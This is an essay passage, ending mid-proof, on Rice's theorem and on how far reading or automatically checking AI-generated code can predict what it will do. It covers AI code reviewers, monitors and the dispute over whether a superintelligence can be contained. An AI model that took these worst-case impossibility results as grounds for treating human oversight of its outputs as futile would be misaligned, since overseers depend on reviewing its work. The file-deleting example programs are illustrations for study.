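# Rice's theorem and the limits of predicting a program's effects by reading it

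## The claim that a person who reads and runs generated code stays in control

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the study of what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. Roughly, no procedure can correctly determine how every computer program will behave. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in 1951, long before AI systems wrote software. They now write a great deal of it, and a person usually reads the program before running it. A *generated program* is one that an AI system writes and hands to a person, who decides whether to run it. The theorem bears on what that person can learn by reading the program.

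There is a simple and good case that the person stays in control. An AI system that writes code produces text, which cannot delete files or send money until someone runs it. Before then, the person can read it, change it, ask for another version or discard it, so any harm the program does follows from a person's decision to run it. Code is also easier to inspect than most things people have to trust, such as an employee's intentions, because its instructions are written out.

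The idea is older than today's coding systems. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) distinguished a "tool", which displays information that its user can use or discard, from an "agent", which carries out the action itself.

Some current products follow the same pattern. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has a Manual mode that starts with permission only to read. It asks for approval before it edits a file, runs a test or executes a command that could change the system. Anthropic tells users, "You're responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval." The Linux kernel project similarly requires whoever submits a change to review all the AI-generated code in it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not add the sign-off line that certifies a contribution.

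The claim applies only when someone reads the code, and Claude Code has settings that don't require this. In Accept Edits mode, the tool edits files and runs a fixed set of file commands inside the working folder without asking, including the command that deletes files. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classes as unsafe, though the tool still refers some actions to the user. Even in Manual mode, a user can approve an action once and allow it from then on. Someone who works this way has delegated the reading, so the strong form of the claim no longer applies to them. The interesting case is the one most favourable to the claim, where a person does read the program and decide whether to run it.

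### How much code AI systems write

Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reports in *Cloud Next '26* that AI generated 75% of the company's new code as of April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) puts the 2024 figure at 25%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

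These are the companies' own figures, and both companies sell coding tools. The figures also can't be safely compared. Anthropic counts the lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude, and considers the result conservative, partly because its attribution misses some lines. Its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Pichai's post gives no method. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports that by October he was calling the percentage "meaningless", on the grounds that AI now influences every part of the code Google touches.

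Estimates from outside the two companies are much lower. Fortune (2026) reports a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on the code-hosting site GitHub, and a smaller share of those from elsewhere. In a survey by the code-checking company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), which reports the survey, adds that nobody has measured the share for the industry as a whole. Some of the gap is probably due to timing, since both estimates describe code from 2025 or earlier. Still, I think Google and Anthropic are well ahead of most of the industry.

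The volume matters as much as the share, because someone has to read the code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that counting lines overstates productivity gains, but reviewers still have to read those lines, and the company reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge.

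### A program's text and its behaviour

*Source code* is the text of a program in a programming language. Running, or executing, the program means having a computer carry out the instructions in that text. Even if the text doesn't change, the program's behaviour can vary with its input, the files on the machine and any other code it calls.

A *syntactic property* belongs to the text, such as "contains no delete command". A *semantic property* belongs to what the program does when it runs, such as "never deletes a file". Three lines of Python show the difference:

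```python
import os
action = getattr(os, "re" + "move")
action("report.txt")
```

The first line loads Python's standard module for dealing with the operating system. The second joins "re" and "move" to form the name of that module's file-deleting command, and looks the command up. The third applies it to a file. A search of the text for "remove" or "delete" finds nothing, even though the program deletes a file. Conversely, a program may contain the delete command on a line that never runs. The example shows only that a program's text is different from its effects, which are what the reader wants to know. It isn't evidence against reading code, because anyone who knows Python will see at once what the code does.

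A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether each AI-written program may run. The gatekeeper applies three specifications, one at a time. The first is that the program must never perform a forbidden operation, which he pictures as opening a safe. The second is that its published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos the program received. The third is that the program must eventually answer every request.

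Both specifications can be stated exactly. For the safe, let B(*p*, *t*) mean that program *p*, started on a fixed input, performs the forbidden operation within *t* steps. Then *p* meets the specification if B(*p*, *t*) is false for every *t*. For the requests, let A(*p*, *n*, *t*) mean that *p* has answered request *n* within *t* steps. Then *p* meets the specification if, for every *n*, there is some *t* that makes A(*p*, *n*, *t*) true. It is easy to check B(*p*, *t*) or A(*p*, *n*, *t*) for given values by running *p* for *t* steps, but neither specification sets a limit on *t*.

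An *algorithm* is a finite list of exact steps that a machine can follow without judgement, like the method for long division. A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if one algorithm always finishes and answers it correctly for every program. It is *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists. "Does the text contain the word 'remove'?" is decidable, because an algorithm can search the text from beginning to end. An undecidable question may still be easy to answer for a particular program, since the definition concerns all programs.

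The best-known undecidable question is the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Running the program can confirm that it stops, but a program that is still running after a week might stop a minute later. Halting is therefore *confirmable*, which means that some procedure eventually outputs "yes" for every program that has the property and never for one that lacks it, though it may run forever on the latter. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm that is conclusive only when it sounds.

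These definitions apply fully to general-purpose languages. Such languages are called *Turing-complete*, after the mathematician Alan Turing, which means they can express any computation a computer could perform with unlimited time and memory. Python, C and JavaScript are Turing-complete if one ignores the memory limits of real machines. Some languages have no way to repeat steps indefinitely. Every program in such a language stops, so the halting question has the same answer for all of them.

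Besides reading a program, people can check it in two other ways. *Static analysis* uses a tool to examine the program's text without running it; the word search above is a very crude example. A *test* runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the tester expected.

### Permission, foresight and correction

"Control" can mean several things in the claim, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

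A person can have three kinds of control over a program. *Permission* is deciding whether the program runs, which a person can do with little idea of what will happen. *Foresight* is knowing what the program will do. *Correction* is being able to stop the program and reverse its effects.

People clearly give permission for generated code. Claude Code in Manual mode waits for the user's approval, and Pichai says that engineers at Google approve its AI-generated code. A sceptic can accept this and still dispute how well those people foresee what the code will do and what anyone can do about a mistake afterwards, neither of which a count of approvals measures.

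Software companies routinely correct mistakes with a *rollback*, which reverses a change they had already accepted. According to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*, Pichai said that code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by about a third in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. That is encouraging, but four weeks is a short time, and Mint points out that the numbers do not establish how much of the improvement is due to AI. Fewer rollbacks could also mean that engineers noticed fewer of the faults. Even when engineers do roll back a change, restoring the earlier code does not recall an e-mail that the newer code has already sent.

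### Three grounds for doubt

Rice's theorem matters here because of undecidability. If no algorithm can settle questions about behaviour for every program, a person with only the text may also lack a reliable general method. The theorem has the certainty of mathematical proof, but it concerns the worst case. Pérez-Acle states explicitly that his own impossibility theorems give no probability of harm. Other evidence is needed to show how much the worst case matters in practice. The record of *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a particular program meets its specification, shows what engineers can achieve for single programs and how much work this takes. Experiments in which programmers read code and predict its behaviour measure how well people do without a proof.

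Someone who distrusts their own reading can test the program first, but most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. The evidence on the limits of testing is largely statistical and covers how low a failure rate a given number of passed tests can support and how many known faults real test suites catch.

The remaining ground is *emergent behaviour*, which arises from interactions among a system's parts, load and environment and is not visible in any one part's code. A person could understand a generated program perfectly and still not know what it will do alongside the other software already running. Most of the evidence comes from reports that engineers write after a deployed system fails. These reports can establish that a kind of failure happens, and often how, but they are a poor guide to how frequently it happens because people rarely write reports about programs that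 worked. They also help show whether people can correct failures they did not foresee, since they often record how long the engineers took to notice the failure and what they could still undo.

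## Rice's theorem: what it says and how it is proved

Rice's theorem depends on an older result, that the halting problem is undecidable. Turing published a proof of this in 1937. His proof is short enough to give in full, and most later impossibility results about programs reuse its argument with small changes.

### The halting problem

Suppose someone has written a function, `halts(p, x)`, which takes the text of a program `p` and an input `x`. It always finishes. It returns true if `p` would eventually stop on `x`, and false if `p` would run forever. The function can be as long and clever as its author likes, and it can work by reading `p`, by running it, or by some method nobody has thought of yet. Anyone who had it could write this second function:

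```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
    else:
        return
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program and uses `halts` to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. A program's own text is a valid input; a word-counting program, for example, can count the words in its own source code. If `halts` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns false, `contrary` stops at once.

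When `contrary` runs on its own text, `halts` gives the wrong answer about it. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns true, `contrary` loops forever, and if it returns false, `contrary` stops immediately. The only assumption was that somebody had written a correct `halts`, so nobody can write one.

The proof also shows how to construct, for any attempt at `halts`, a particular program on which that attempt fails. Fixing the attempt doesn't help, because the fixed version has its own `contrary`. An author can at most avoid wrong answers, by letting `halts` run forever or output "don't know" on programs it can't decide.

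Running a program until it stops confirms that it halts, but no procedure can confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it does so. If such a procedure existed, one could run it alongside the program, alternating one step of each. Eventually either the program would halt or the procedure would confirm that it never will. This would decide the halting problem, which is undecidable.

### What the theorem states

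Rice proved his theorem in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University in 1951 and published it in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society* in 1953. The theorem concerns the function a program computes, that is, the output it gives for each input, or no output if it runs forever. Programs with very different texts can compute the same function. For example, one program might square a number by multiplying it by itself, and another by repeated addition.

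A property of programs is a property of the function they compute if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. The property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial property of the function a program computes is undecidable.

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it returns 0 on all inputs, whether it returns 0 on at least one input, or whether it correctly squares numbers. Nor can any algorithm decide for every pair of programs whether they compute the same function, which is what someone needs to know when checking that an AI system's rewrite of an old program behaves the same as the original.

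Both conditions matter. "Either stops or doesn't stop" is true of every program, so a checker can always output "yes" without reading the program and be right. "Contains a loop" is non-trivial, but it is a property of the program's text, and searching the text can decide it. "Stops within five steps" is a property of how a program runs, not of the function it computes, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function. It can be decided by running the program for five steps. More generally, adding a time limit changes the question.

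Rice's original statement doesn't strictly cover deleting a file either, because that is an action rather than an output. Pérez-Acle extends the theorem to everything an observer can see a program do, including forbidden operations, published values and final answers. He shows that any rule is undecidable if it depends only on this visible behaviour and some programs follow it while others break it. The proof is nearly the same as the one for functions.

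### The proof

We take any non-trivial property of the function a program computes, and a program `idle` that runs forever on every input and so never outputs anything. We can assume that `idle` lacks the property. If it has the property, as it would with "never outputs 7", we use the opposite property instead, because a procedure that decides one also decides the other, with the answers swapped. Since the property is non-trivial, some program has it, and we call that program `target`.

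Now take any program `a` and any input `i`, and write a new program:

```python
def t(j):
    a(i)
    return target(j)
```

On input `j`, the program `t` first runs `a` on `i` and throws the result away. It then runs `target` on `j`.

If `a` stops on `i`, then `t` always reaches its last line and computes the same function as `target`, only more slowly, so `t` has the property. If `a` runs forever on `i`, then `t` never reaches its last line, whatever its input. It computes the same empty function as `idle`, so it lacks the property. Therefore, `t` has the property exactly when `a` stops on `i`.

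Anyone with a procedure for deciding the property could therefore decide the halting problem by writing out the text of `t` and applying the procedure to it, without running `t`. Since nobody can decide the halting problem, no such procedure exists. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a *reduction*, because it reduces a problem known to be unsolvable to the one in question.

The proof does not apply to properties of a program's text. If the property were "shorter than ten lines", `target` could have it and `t` could lack it even though both compute the same function.

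Here is the same reduction for the specification "never deletes the file". Suppose `never_deletes` is a procedure that always gives the right answer:

```text
halts(a, i):
    t = the text of this program:
            run a on i, with a's own access to files switched off
            delete report.txt
    return not never_deletes(t)
```

The program `t` deletes the file if `a` finishes, and otherwise never touches it. The program `a` must run without file access because it might otherwise delete the file itself before finishing. Pérez-Acle credits this construction to Alfonseca and colleagues, who used it for harmful actions in general.

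A reviewer can see the delete command in `t` and knows what it does, but not whether the program will ever run it. They could refuse every program that contains such a command, which is often sensible, but would then refuse some that never delete anything.

### Two short programs whose behaviour nobody knows

A program can be short, tidy and clear, and a reader may still be unable to tell what it will do. So the difficulty doesn't depend on the arbitrary program `a` being large or badly written.

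```python
import os

def is_prime(n):
    return n > 1 and all(n % d != 0 for d in range(2, n))

n = 4
while any(is_prime(p) and is_prime(n - p) for p in range(2, n)):
    n += 2
os.remove("report.txt")
```

This program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for two prime numbers that add up to each one, such as 3 + 5 for 8. If it finds a pair, it moves on to the next even number. If it doesn't, it deletes the file.

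So the file is safe exactly when every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which MathWorld's *Goldbach Conjecture* traces to a 1742 letter from Christian Goldbach to Leonhard Euler. Explaining Science (2019), in a page updated in November 2026, reports that nobody has proved or refuted it. According to *Goldbach conjecture verification*, a computation had checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 by April 2012.

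Pérez-Acle, who uses this program as an example, ran his own version with time limits of up to a million steps, and it passed the test at every limit. As a control, he tried a similar program based on the false conjecture that every square number is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. Running a program finds a violation if it occurs within the time limit.

The other example, a Turing machine called Antihydra, is smaller still. A *Turing machine* is Turing's simple model of a computer. It has a head that moves along an endless tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and it is always in one of a fixed number of states. A table sets out, for each state and symbol, what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Antihydra has six states and two symbols, so its table has 12 entries. One entry is blank, and the machine stops if it reaches it. BusyBeaverWiki's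 *Antihydra* credits one contributor, mxdys, with first reporting the machine's behaviour in June 2024, and another, Racheline, with finding the arithmetic behind it soon afterwards.

The arithmetic is simple. Start with 8 and keep adding half of the number to itself, rounding the half down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202 and so on. Stop if at any point the odd numbers so far are more than twice as many as the even ones. With a deletion added at the end, this becomes:

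```python
import os

h, c = 8, 0
while c != -1:
    c += 2 if h % 2 == 0 else -1
    h += h // 2
os.remove("report.txt")
```

The counter `c` goes up by 2 for each even number and down by 1 for each odd number. Nobody knows whether it ever reaches −1.

It almost certainly doesn't. Suppose each number were odd or even with equal probability, like a coin toss. Let P(*n*) be the chance that the counter ever reaches −1 when it now stands at *n*. The next toss takes it either to *n* − 1 or to *n* + 2, so

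P(*n*) = ½P(*n* − 1) + ½P(*n* + 2).

The solution that fits the problem is P(*n*) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(*n*+1), or roughly 0.618^(*n*+1). People have simulated 2^38 (about 275 billion) rounds, after which the counter is above 2^37. The probability of a return from that height has more than 28 billion zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

However, each number is determined by the one before, so the numbers aren't random like coin tosses. To turn the estimate into a proof, someone would have to show that the odd and even numbers stay sufficiently balanced forever. BusyBeaverWiki relates this to Mahler's Z-number problem, an old open question about the fractional parts of multiples of powers of 3/2.

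A reviewer who had to bet on either program should bet that the file survives. The evidence for that bet comes from long computations and some number theory, not from a careful reading of the code.

Antihydra also shows roughly how small a program can be when this happens. bbchallenge, a collaborative project that studies small Turing machines, reports that the longest run of any five-state, two-symbol machine that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops is 47,176,870 steps. To prove this, researchers had to settle the behaviour of every such machine. Extending the proof to six states would require settling the behaviour of Antihydra.

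Understanding how such a machine works is not enough to settle whether it stops. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes a system based on Google's Gemini model that simulates six-state machines, looks for rules that compress many steps into one, and proves those rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematical proofs. According to a Russian press report, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), 11 of the machines had no earlier documented analysis. The researchers now have proven rules for all 11 but still don't know whether any of them stops. They call it speculative to conclude that such machines lie near the limit of what mathematics can prove.

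### Violations and compliance

Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation of "never deletes the file", but watching the Goldbach program for a year without seeing a deletion doesn't show that it complies. No procedure can confirm compliance for every program that complies. Such a procedure, applied to programs of the form "run `a` on `i`, then delete the file", would confirm every case in which `a` runs forever on `i`, which the halting proof rules out. Formal verification can still show that particular programs comply.

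Pérez-Acle's Theorem 1 shows that his other two specifications are worse than this one: that a published report must not depend on a secret, and that a program must eventually answer every request.

| Specification | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never deletes the file | Yes | No |
| Publishes the same report whatever the secret | No | No |
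| Eventually answers every request | No | No |

To see why, suppose a program runs an arbitrary computation and publishes the secret, which is 0 or 1, if and only if the computation stops. The secret is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A procedure that could confirm compliance for every compliant program could therefore confirm that a computation runs forever whenever it does, and no such procedure exists.

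For violations, consider a program that publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0. If the secret is 1, it runs the computation first and publishes 0 only if the computation stops. When the computation stops, the report is the same for both secrets and reveals nothing. When the computation runs forever, the report contains 0 if the secret is 0 and stays empty if the secret is 1, so the program leaks the secret. But nobody can always establish that a report will stay empty, because the 0 may still appear later.

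This result depends on what the observer can see. Pérez-Acle's observer sees the values in the report and their order, but has no clock. Someone with a clock could learn the secret from the delay alone, and the specification for them would be different.

Similar programs work for the specification that every request must be answered. The first runs the arbitrary computation whenever a request arrives, and answers only if the computation stops. It breaks the specification exactly when the computation runs forever, so violations aren't confirmable. The second responds to request number *n* by running the computation for *n* steps. If the computation has stopped by then, the program enters an endless loop; otherwise it answers. It meets the specification exactly when the computation runs forever, so compliance isn't confirmable either.

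The theorem comes from a single-author preprint of November 2026, which calls for much less caution here than it normally would. The ingredients are decades old, as Pérez-Acle points out, and readers can check the constructions in a few minutes.

An older result, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, named after Rice and the logician Norman Shapiro, explains the pattern. If a property of the function a program computes is confirmable, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of it (its outputs on finitely many inputs) does. Intuitively, a procedure that outputs "yes" does so after a finite time, when it can have determined only finitely many of the function's outputs.

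Pérez-Acle proves a version for visible actions. A property is confirmable exactly when an algorithm can list a set of finite records of events such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour includes at least one of them. "Deletes the file" is confirmable because a record ending in the deletion establishes the property, whatever the program does later. "Never deletes the file" isn't, because any record without a deletion could be followed by one. "Answers every request" isn't either, because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

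He advises people who write specifications to ask for something the program visibly does, such as "publishes a signed statement before acting" or "calls the audit function on input 0", because this can be confirmed. This seems like good advice, but most of what people fear from a generated program is something it should never do. A program that calls the audit function at the start can still delete something at the end.

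### Who the theorem applies to

Rice's theorem is about algorithms, so it applies to every tool that examines programs, from a simple word search to an elaborate static analyser. It also applies to AI models that review code, because a model of any size or training is itself a program.

Rice's theorem also rules out a randomised checker that gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 on every program. This is relevant to language models because they usually pick their words partly at random. If such a checker existed, an ordinary algorithm could work out which of its answers was more probable and output that one, as Pérez-Acle notes. That algorithm would always be right, which Rice's theorem shows is impossible. Randomness in the AI system that writes the code makes no difference either, because the reviewer still receives one particular program.

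A person or team that follows a fixed checklist or review procedure without using judgement is carrying out an algorithm by hand, and can't do better than a machine that follows the same steps. Adding steps may well catch more faults, but a machine could follow those too.

Pérez-Acle also shows that for every *sound* checker, meaning one that never passes a program that breaks the rule, there is a safe program of about the same length as the checker that it doesn't pass. The program contains the checker's code and, by a standard trick, can refer to its own text. It searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof that the program is safe, and deletes the file if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the checker would pass a program that deletes the file, which a sound checker never does. So the search goes on forever and the program never deletes the file, but the checker can't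 pass the program.

He built these programs for four simple sound checkers, between 64 and 409 characters long. Each program was less than 950 characters longer than its checker. None of the checkers passed its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

The paragraph before last is itself a short proof that such a program is safe, which a person can follow and the checker can't use. Panigrahy and Sharan, in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, develop this into a theorem about AI systems. They allow the system to answer "don't know", and define three terms:

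- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer.
- A group of people *trust* a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can prove the answer to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving that problem.

They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. In the simplest version, an AI checker `A` always finishes, and outputs "well-behaved" only for programs that always stop. The awkward program is:

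```text
goedel_program():
    if A(goedel_program) == "well-behaved":
        loop forever
    else:
        return 0
```

If `A` output "well-behaved", the program would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate `A` therefore outputs something else, and the program returns 0 and stops. Anyone who trusts `A` can conclude from this that the program is well-behaved, but `A` can never output that conclusion.

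Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to every non-trivial semantic property, including whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that `A` always finishes and that running `A` doesn't itself bring about the property. They also show that even if `A` may give probabilities that are only within 0.25 of the true ones, there is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99 and on which `A` always abstains. If a new version of `A` is trained to handle that program, there will be another such program for the new version.

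"Human-level" is a very demanding standard here, because a system falls short of it by failing on a single program that people can handle. Panigrahy and Sharan say that the result is about the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The human proof also depends on trusting that `A` is accurate. If it isn't, `A` might output "well-behaved", and the program that people had proved would stop would then run forever.

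### The objection from human insight

Some people will reply that good reviewers understand the program rather than follow a checklist, and that understanding is not an algorithm. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose gave well-known arguments of this kind. They relied on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any sufficiently expressive formal system contains true statements that it can't prove. They argued that people can see that these statements are true, and so have a mathematical insight that no machine has.

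Panigrahy and Sharan describe this argument as heavily contested and don't rely on it. A central objection is that people can't be certain their own reasoning is sound. Someone who concludes that `goedel_program` stops is assuming that `A` is accurate. To have the same advantage over every possible machine, including one that reasoned exactly as they do, they would have to know that their own reasoning never goes wrong.

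Still, the reply is partly right, because Rice's theorem doesn't establish that a human reader must fail. The theorem applies only to algorithms, and nobody has proved that human judgement is one. The proofs above also work by putting a copy of the checker inside the program, which nobody can do with a person.

Even if human insight escapes the theorem, it would help a reviewer only if it gave the right answer for whatever program they were reading, and there's little sign that it does. Nobody has proved or disproved Goldbach's conjecture in more than 280 years, and nobody knows whether Antihydra, a program that fits on a few lines, ever halts.

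On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the AI system Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he guided Claude towards the right approach and that Claude surprised him near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Two organisations that work on Lean have expressed confidence in it after checking it with software, but there is no conventional written explanation yet. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are also working through a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI assistance.

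Someone who believes in human insight can cite Masullo's draft, if it holds up, and Alpöge's guidance, while a sceptic can cite Claude's share of the work and the software that checked it. Neither case comes close to settling whether insight is an algorithm. In both cases, the answer came more than 160 years after the question, whereas someone reviewing a generated program usually has to decide the same day.

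## What the theorem leaves open: single programs, finite machines and time limits

Rice's theorem does not prevent us from working out what a given program will do, though people often think it does. The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* argued that, because no algorithm can reliably analyse arbitrary programs, one AI system could never learn from another's source code how it makes decisions. The first reply pointed out that a program consisting only of `return 0` obviously stops, even though the halting problem is undecidable.

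By Rice's theorem, for every checker there is a program it fails on, but no single program defeats every checker. Suppose one checker outputs "safe" for every program and another outputs "unsafe" for every program. Both are useless, but for any given program, one of them is right. One of them is right even about the Goldbach program from the previous section, though nobody knows which.

The same goes for any finite collection of programs. As Pérez-Acle observes, for any limit on length there is a finite table that correctly lists which programs up to that length are safe. But no algorithm can produce the table for every limit, because we could then use it to decide whether any program is safe by generating a table that covers the program's length and looking the program up.

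### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

The best-known dispute over this point concerns *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than the brightest people. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that computability theory makes it impossible to guarantee that such a system does no harm.

They divide the task into two problems. The harming problem is to decide whether a program R, given an input D, will harm humans. The control problem is to let R run on D if and only if it won't harm them. Solving the control problem requires solving the harming problem, which they prove undecidable with the same construction this report used for deleting a file, in which a program runs an arbitrary program and then does something harmful.

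Rice's theorem shows only that no algorithm can judge every program, and a superintelligence would be one program. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, could include any program for it to simulate. They also assume that it can take at least one harmful action. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it. They reject formal verification as a solution, arguing that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling.

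The paper attracted a lot of press coverage, and in February 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. The reply gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Anyone can predict what this program will do. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. One of the reply's authors wrote in the forum thread that this type of reasoning "proves too much", since it implies that nobody can show anything about any program.

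CSER also disputes the assumption about simulation. Engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and a useful system would have little reason to run them. Similarly, a person could in principle carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people have reasons for choosing what they calculate.

The second reply is the better one. An *interpreter* is a program that takes another program as input and runs it. It is one particular program, but no algorithm can determine for every input whether it will delete a file, because that is the original question about all programs. So pointing out that a superintelligence would be a particular program doesn't answer the argument. The argument depends on whether the system runs whatever its input tells it to. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it does, but don't show that designers can't avoid this.

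Generated programs differ in the same way. A script that renames holiday photos isn't an interpreter, but a program that runs plug-ins, or executes commands that a language model writes at run time, is in effect one. Someone reading the second kind of program can easily see that it *might* delete a file, since the right input would make it do so, but can't tell from the text whether it will.

CSER also claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This seems a little too strong. For example, nobody designed the six-state machine Antihydra to be hard to predict. But engineers don't usually write programs by choosing from a list of small Turing machines.

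The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Alfonseca and colleagues say that people can predict what some programs will do. They expect the best achievable checker to have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Even that small error rate doesn't follow from the theorem, because a checker that may answer "don't know" need never be wrong. CSER grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

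### Systems that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can evaluate every possible AI system, and propose building only systems that are certain to stop. They assume that someone has already written a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true if the output is acceptable.

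The simplest case is a plain neural network, which performs a fixed number of arithmetic operations and so always stops. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2^*L* possible inputs. The question is decidable because one could in theory run the network on every input and apply the judge each time. But even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, which makes about 1.8 × 10^308 possible images, far too many for anyone to check.

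Their less demanding method is to apply the judge to each output while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a stock answer that the judge accepts. This guarantees that no rejected output gets through, without anyone needing to predict what the network will do. The guarantee is only as good as the judge, though, and the stock answer may not be very useful.

The problem returns when a model runs in a loop. A language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so deployed systems stop it after a fixed number of steps. An *agent* puts the model inside a second loop, in which it acts, looks at the result and acts again, and that loop needs a limit too. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole system into a final state it can't leave.

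They also say that guaranteeing a system halts makes its other properties decidable. That is correct if there are only finitely many possible inputs, as with their neural network, but not in general. Pérez-Acle gives a counterexample, in which `a` is any program and `i` any input:

```text
q(n):
    run a on i for n steps
    if a has stopped by then: return 1
    otherwise: return 0
```

Every program of this form stops on every input. It returns 0 on every input exactly when `a` runs forever on `i`, so no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever returns 1. So even if a generated program that accepts files of any size is certain to stop, whether it ever returns a particular value can still be an undecidable kind of question.

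Melo and colleagues say that halting makes it possible to check whether a system behaves well, but doesn't guarantee that it does. They point out that someone could use the same method to build a system that is certain to misbehave.

### Real computers have finite memory

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. Strictly speaking, then, every question about what a program does on a given computer is decidable.

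Suppose a machine has *m* bits of memory, including the record of which instruction comes next, and receives no outside input while it runs. Its *state* is the content of those bits, so it has 2^*m* possible states, and each state determines the next. Within 2^*m* steps, the machine must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. So if it hasn't deleted the file after 2^*m* steps, it never will.

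This decision procedure is complete but useless in practice. For 300 bits (less than 38 bytes), 2^*m* is about 2 × 10^90, and a computer performing 10^18 steps per second would need more than 6 × 10^64 years to perform that many steps. For a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the number of states has about 20 billion digits.

In reply to the finite-memory objection, Melo and colleagues say that the limit has to be one people can actually reach, and suggest something like 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. The same fast computer could run 2^80 steps in two weeks. But a machine with 2^80 states has only ten bytes of memory, enough to store about ten letters of text.

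These figures are for a search through every state, but a little reasoning often makes the search unnecessary. For example, a program that has no means of deleting anything won't delete anything, however much memory it has.

Occasionally the memory limit settles the question. In the Antihydra program, a number grows by half each round, so after *n* rounds it takes up about 0.585*n* bits. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory and no other storage, the number would fill the memory in fewer than 120 billion rounds, and the program would crash. The simulations described earlier ran for more than twice as many rounds without reaching the deletion. The program would therefore never delete the file on that laptop, though whether it would with unlimited memory is still an open question.

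This does not help with the Goldbach program. Every number anyone has checked so far fits in 62 bits, so a computer could check far larger numbers without running short of memory.

For very small machines, people can work out whether each one is safe. Pérez-Acle did this for every model with three, four or five states in a simple family, including 5,153,632 with five. He then compared the results with a crude rule that rejects any model containing the forbidden operation, even if the model never reaches it. The rule never accepted an unsafe model, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states and only 47.3% of those with five.

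### Checking against a time limit

People often want to know what a program will do before some deadline. "Does it delete the file within an hour?" is decidable on any machine, by running the program for an hour in a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach or change. A method that gave the answer in a second by reading the program would be more convenient.

Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always do this. Let `D` be a checker that correctly decides, for every program and every limit *T*, whether the program deletes the file within *T* steps. Then consider this program, which can refer to its own text:

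```text
d():
    if D(d, T) == "permitted":
        delete report.txt
    else:
        stop
```

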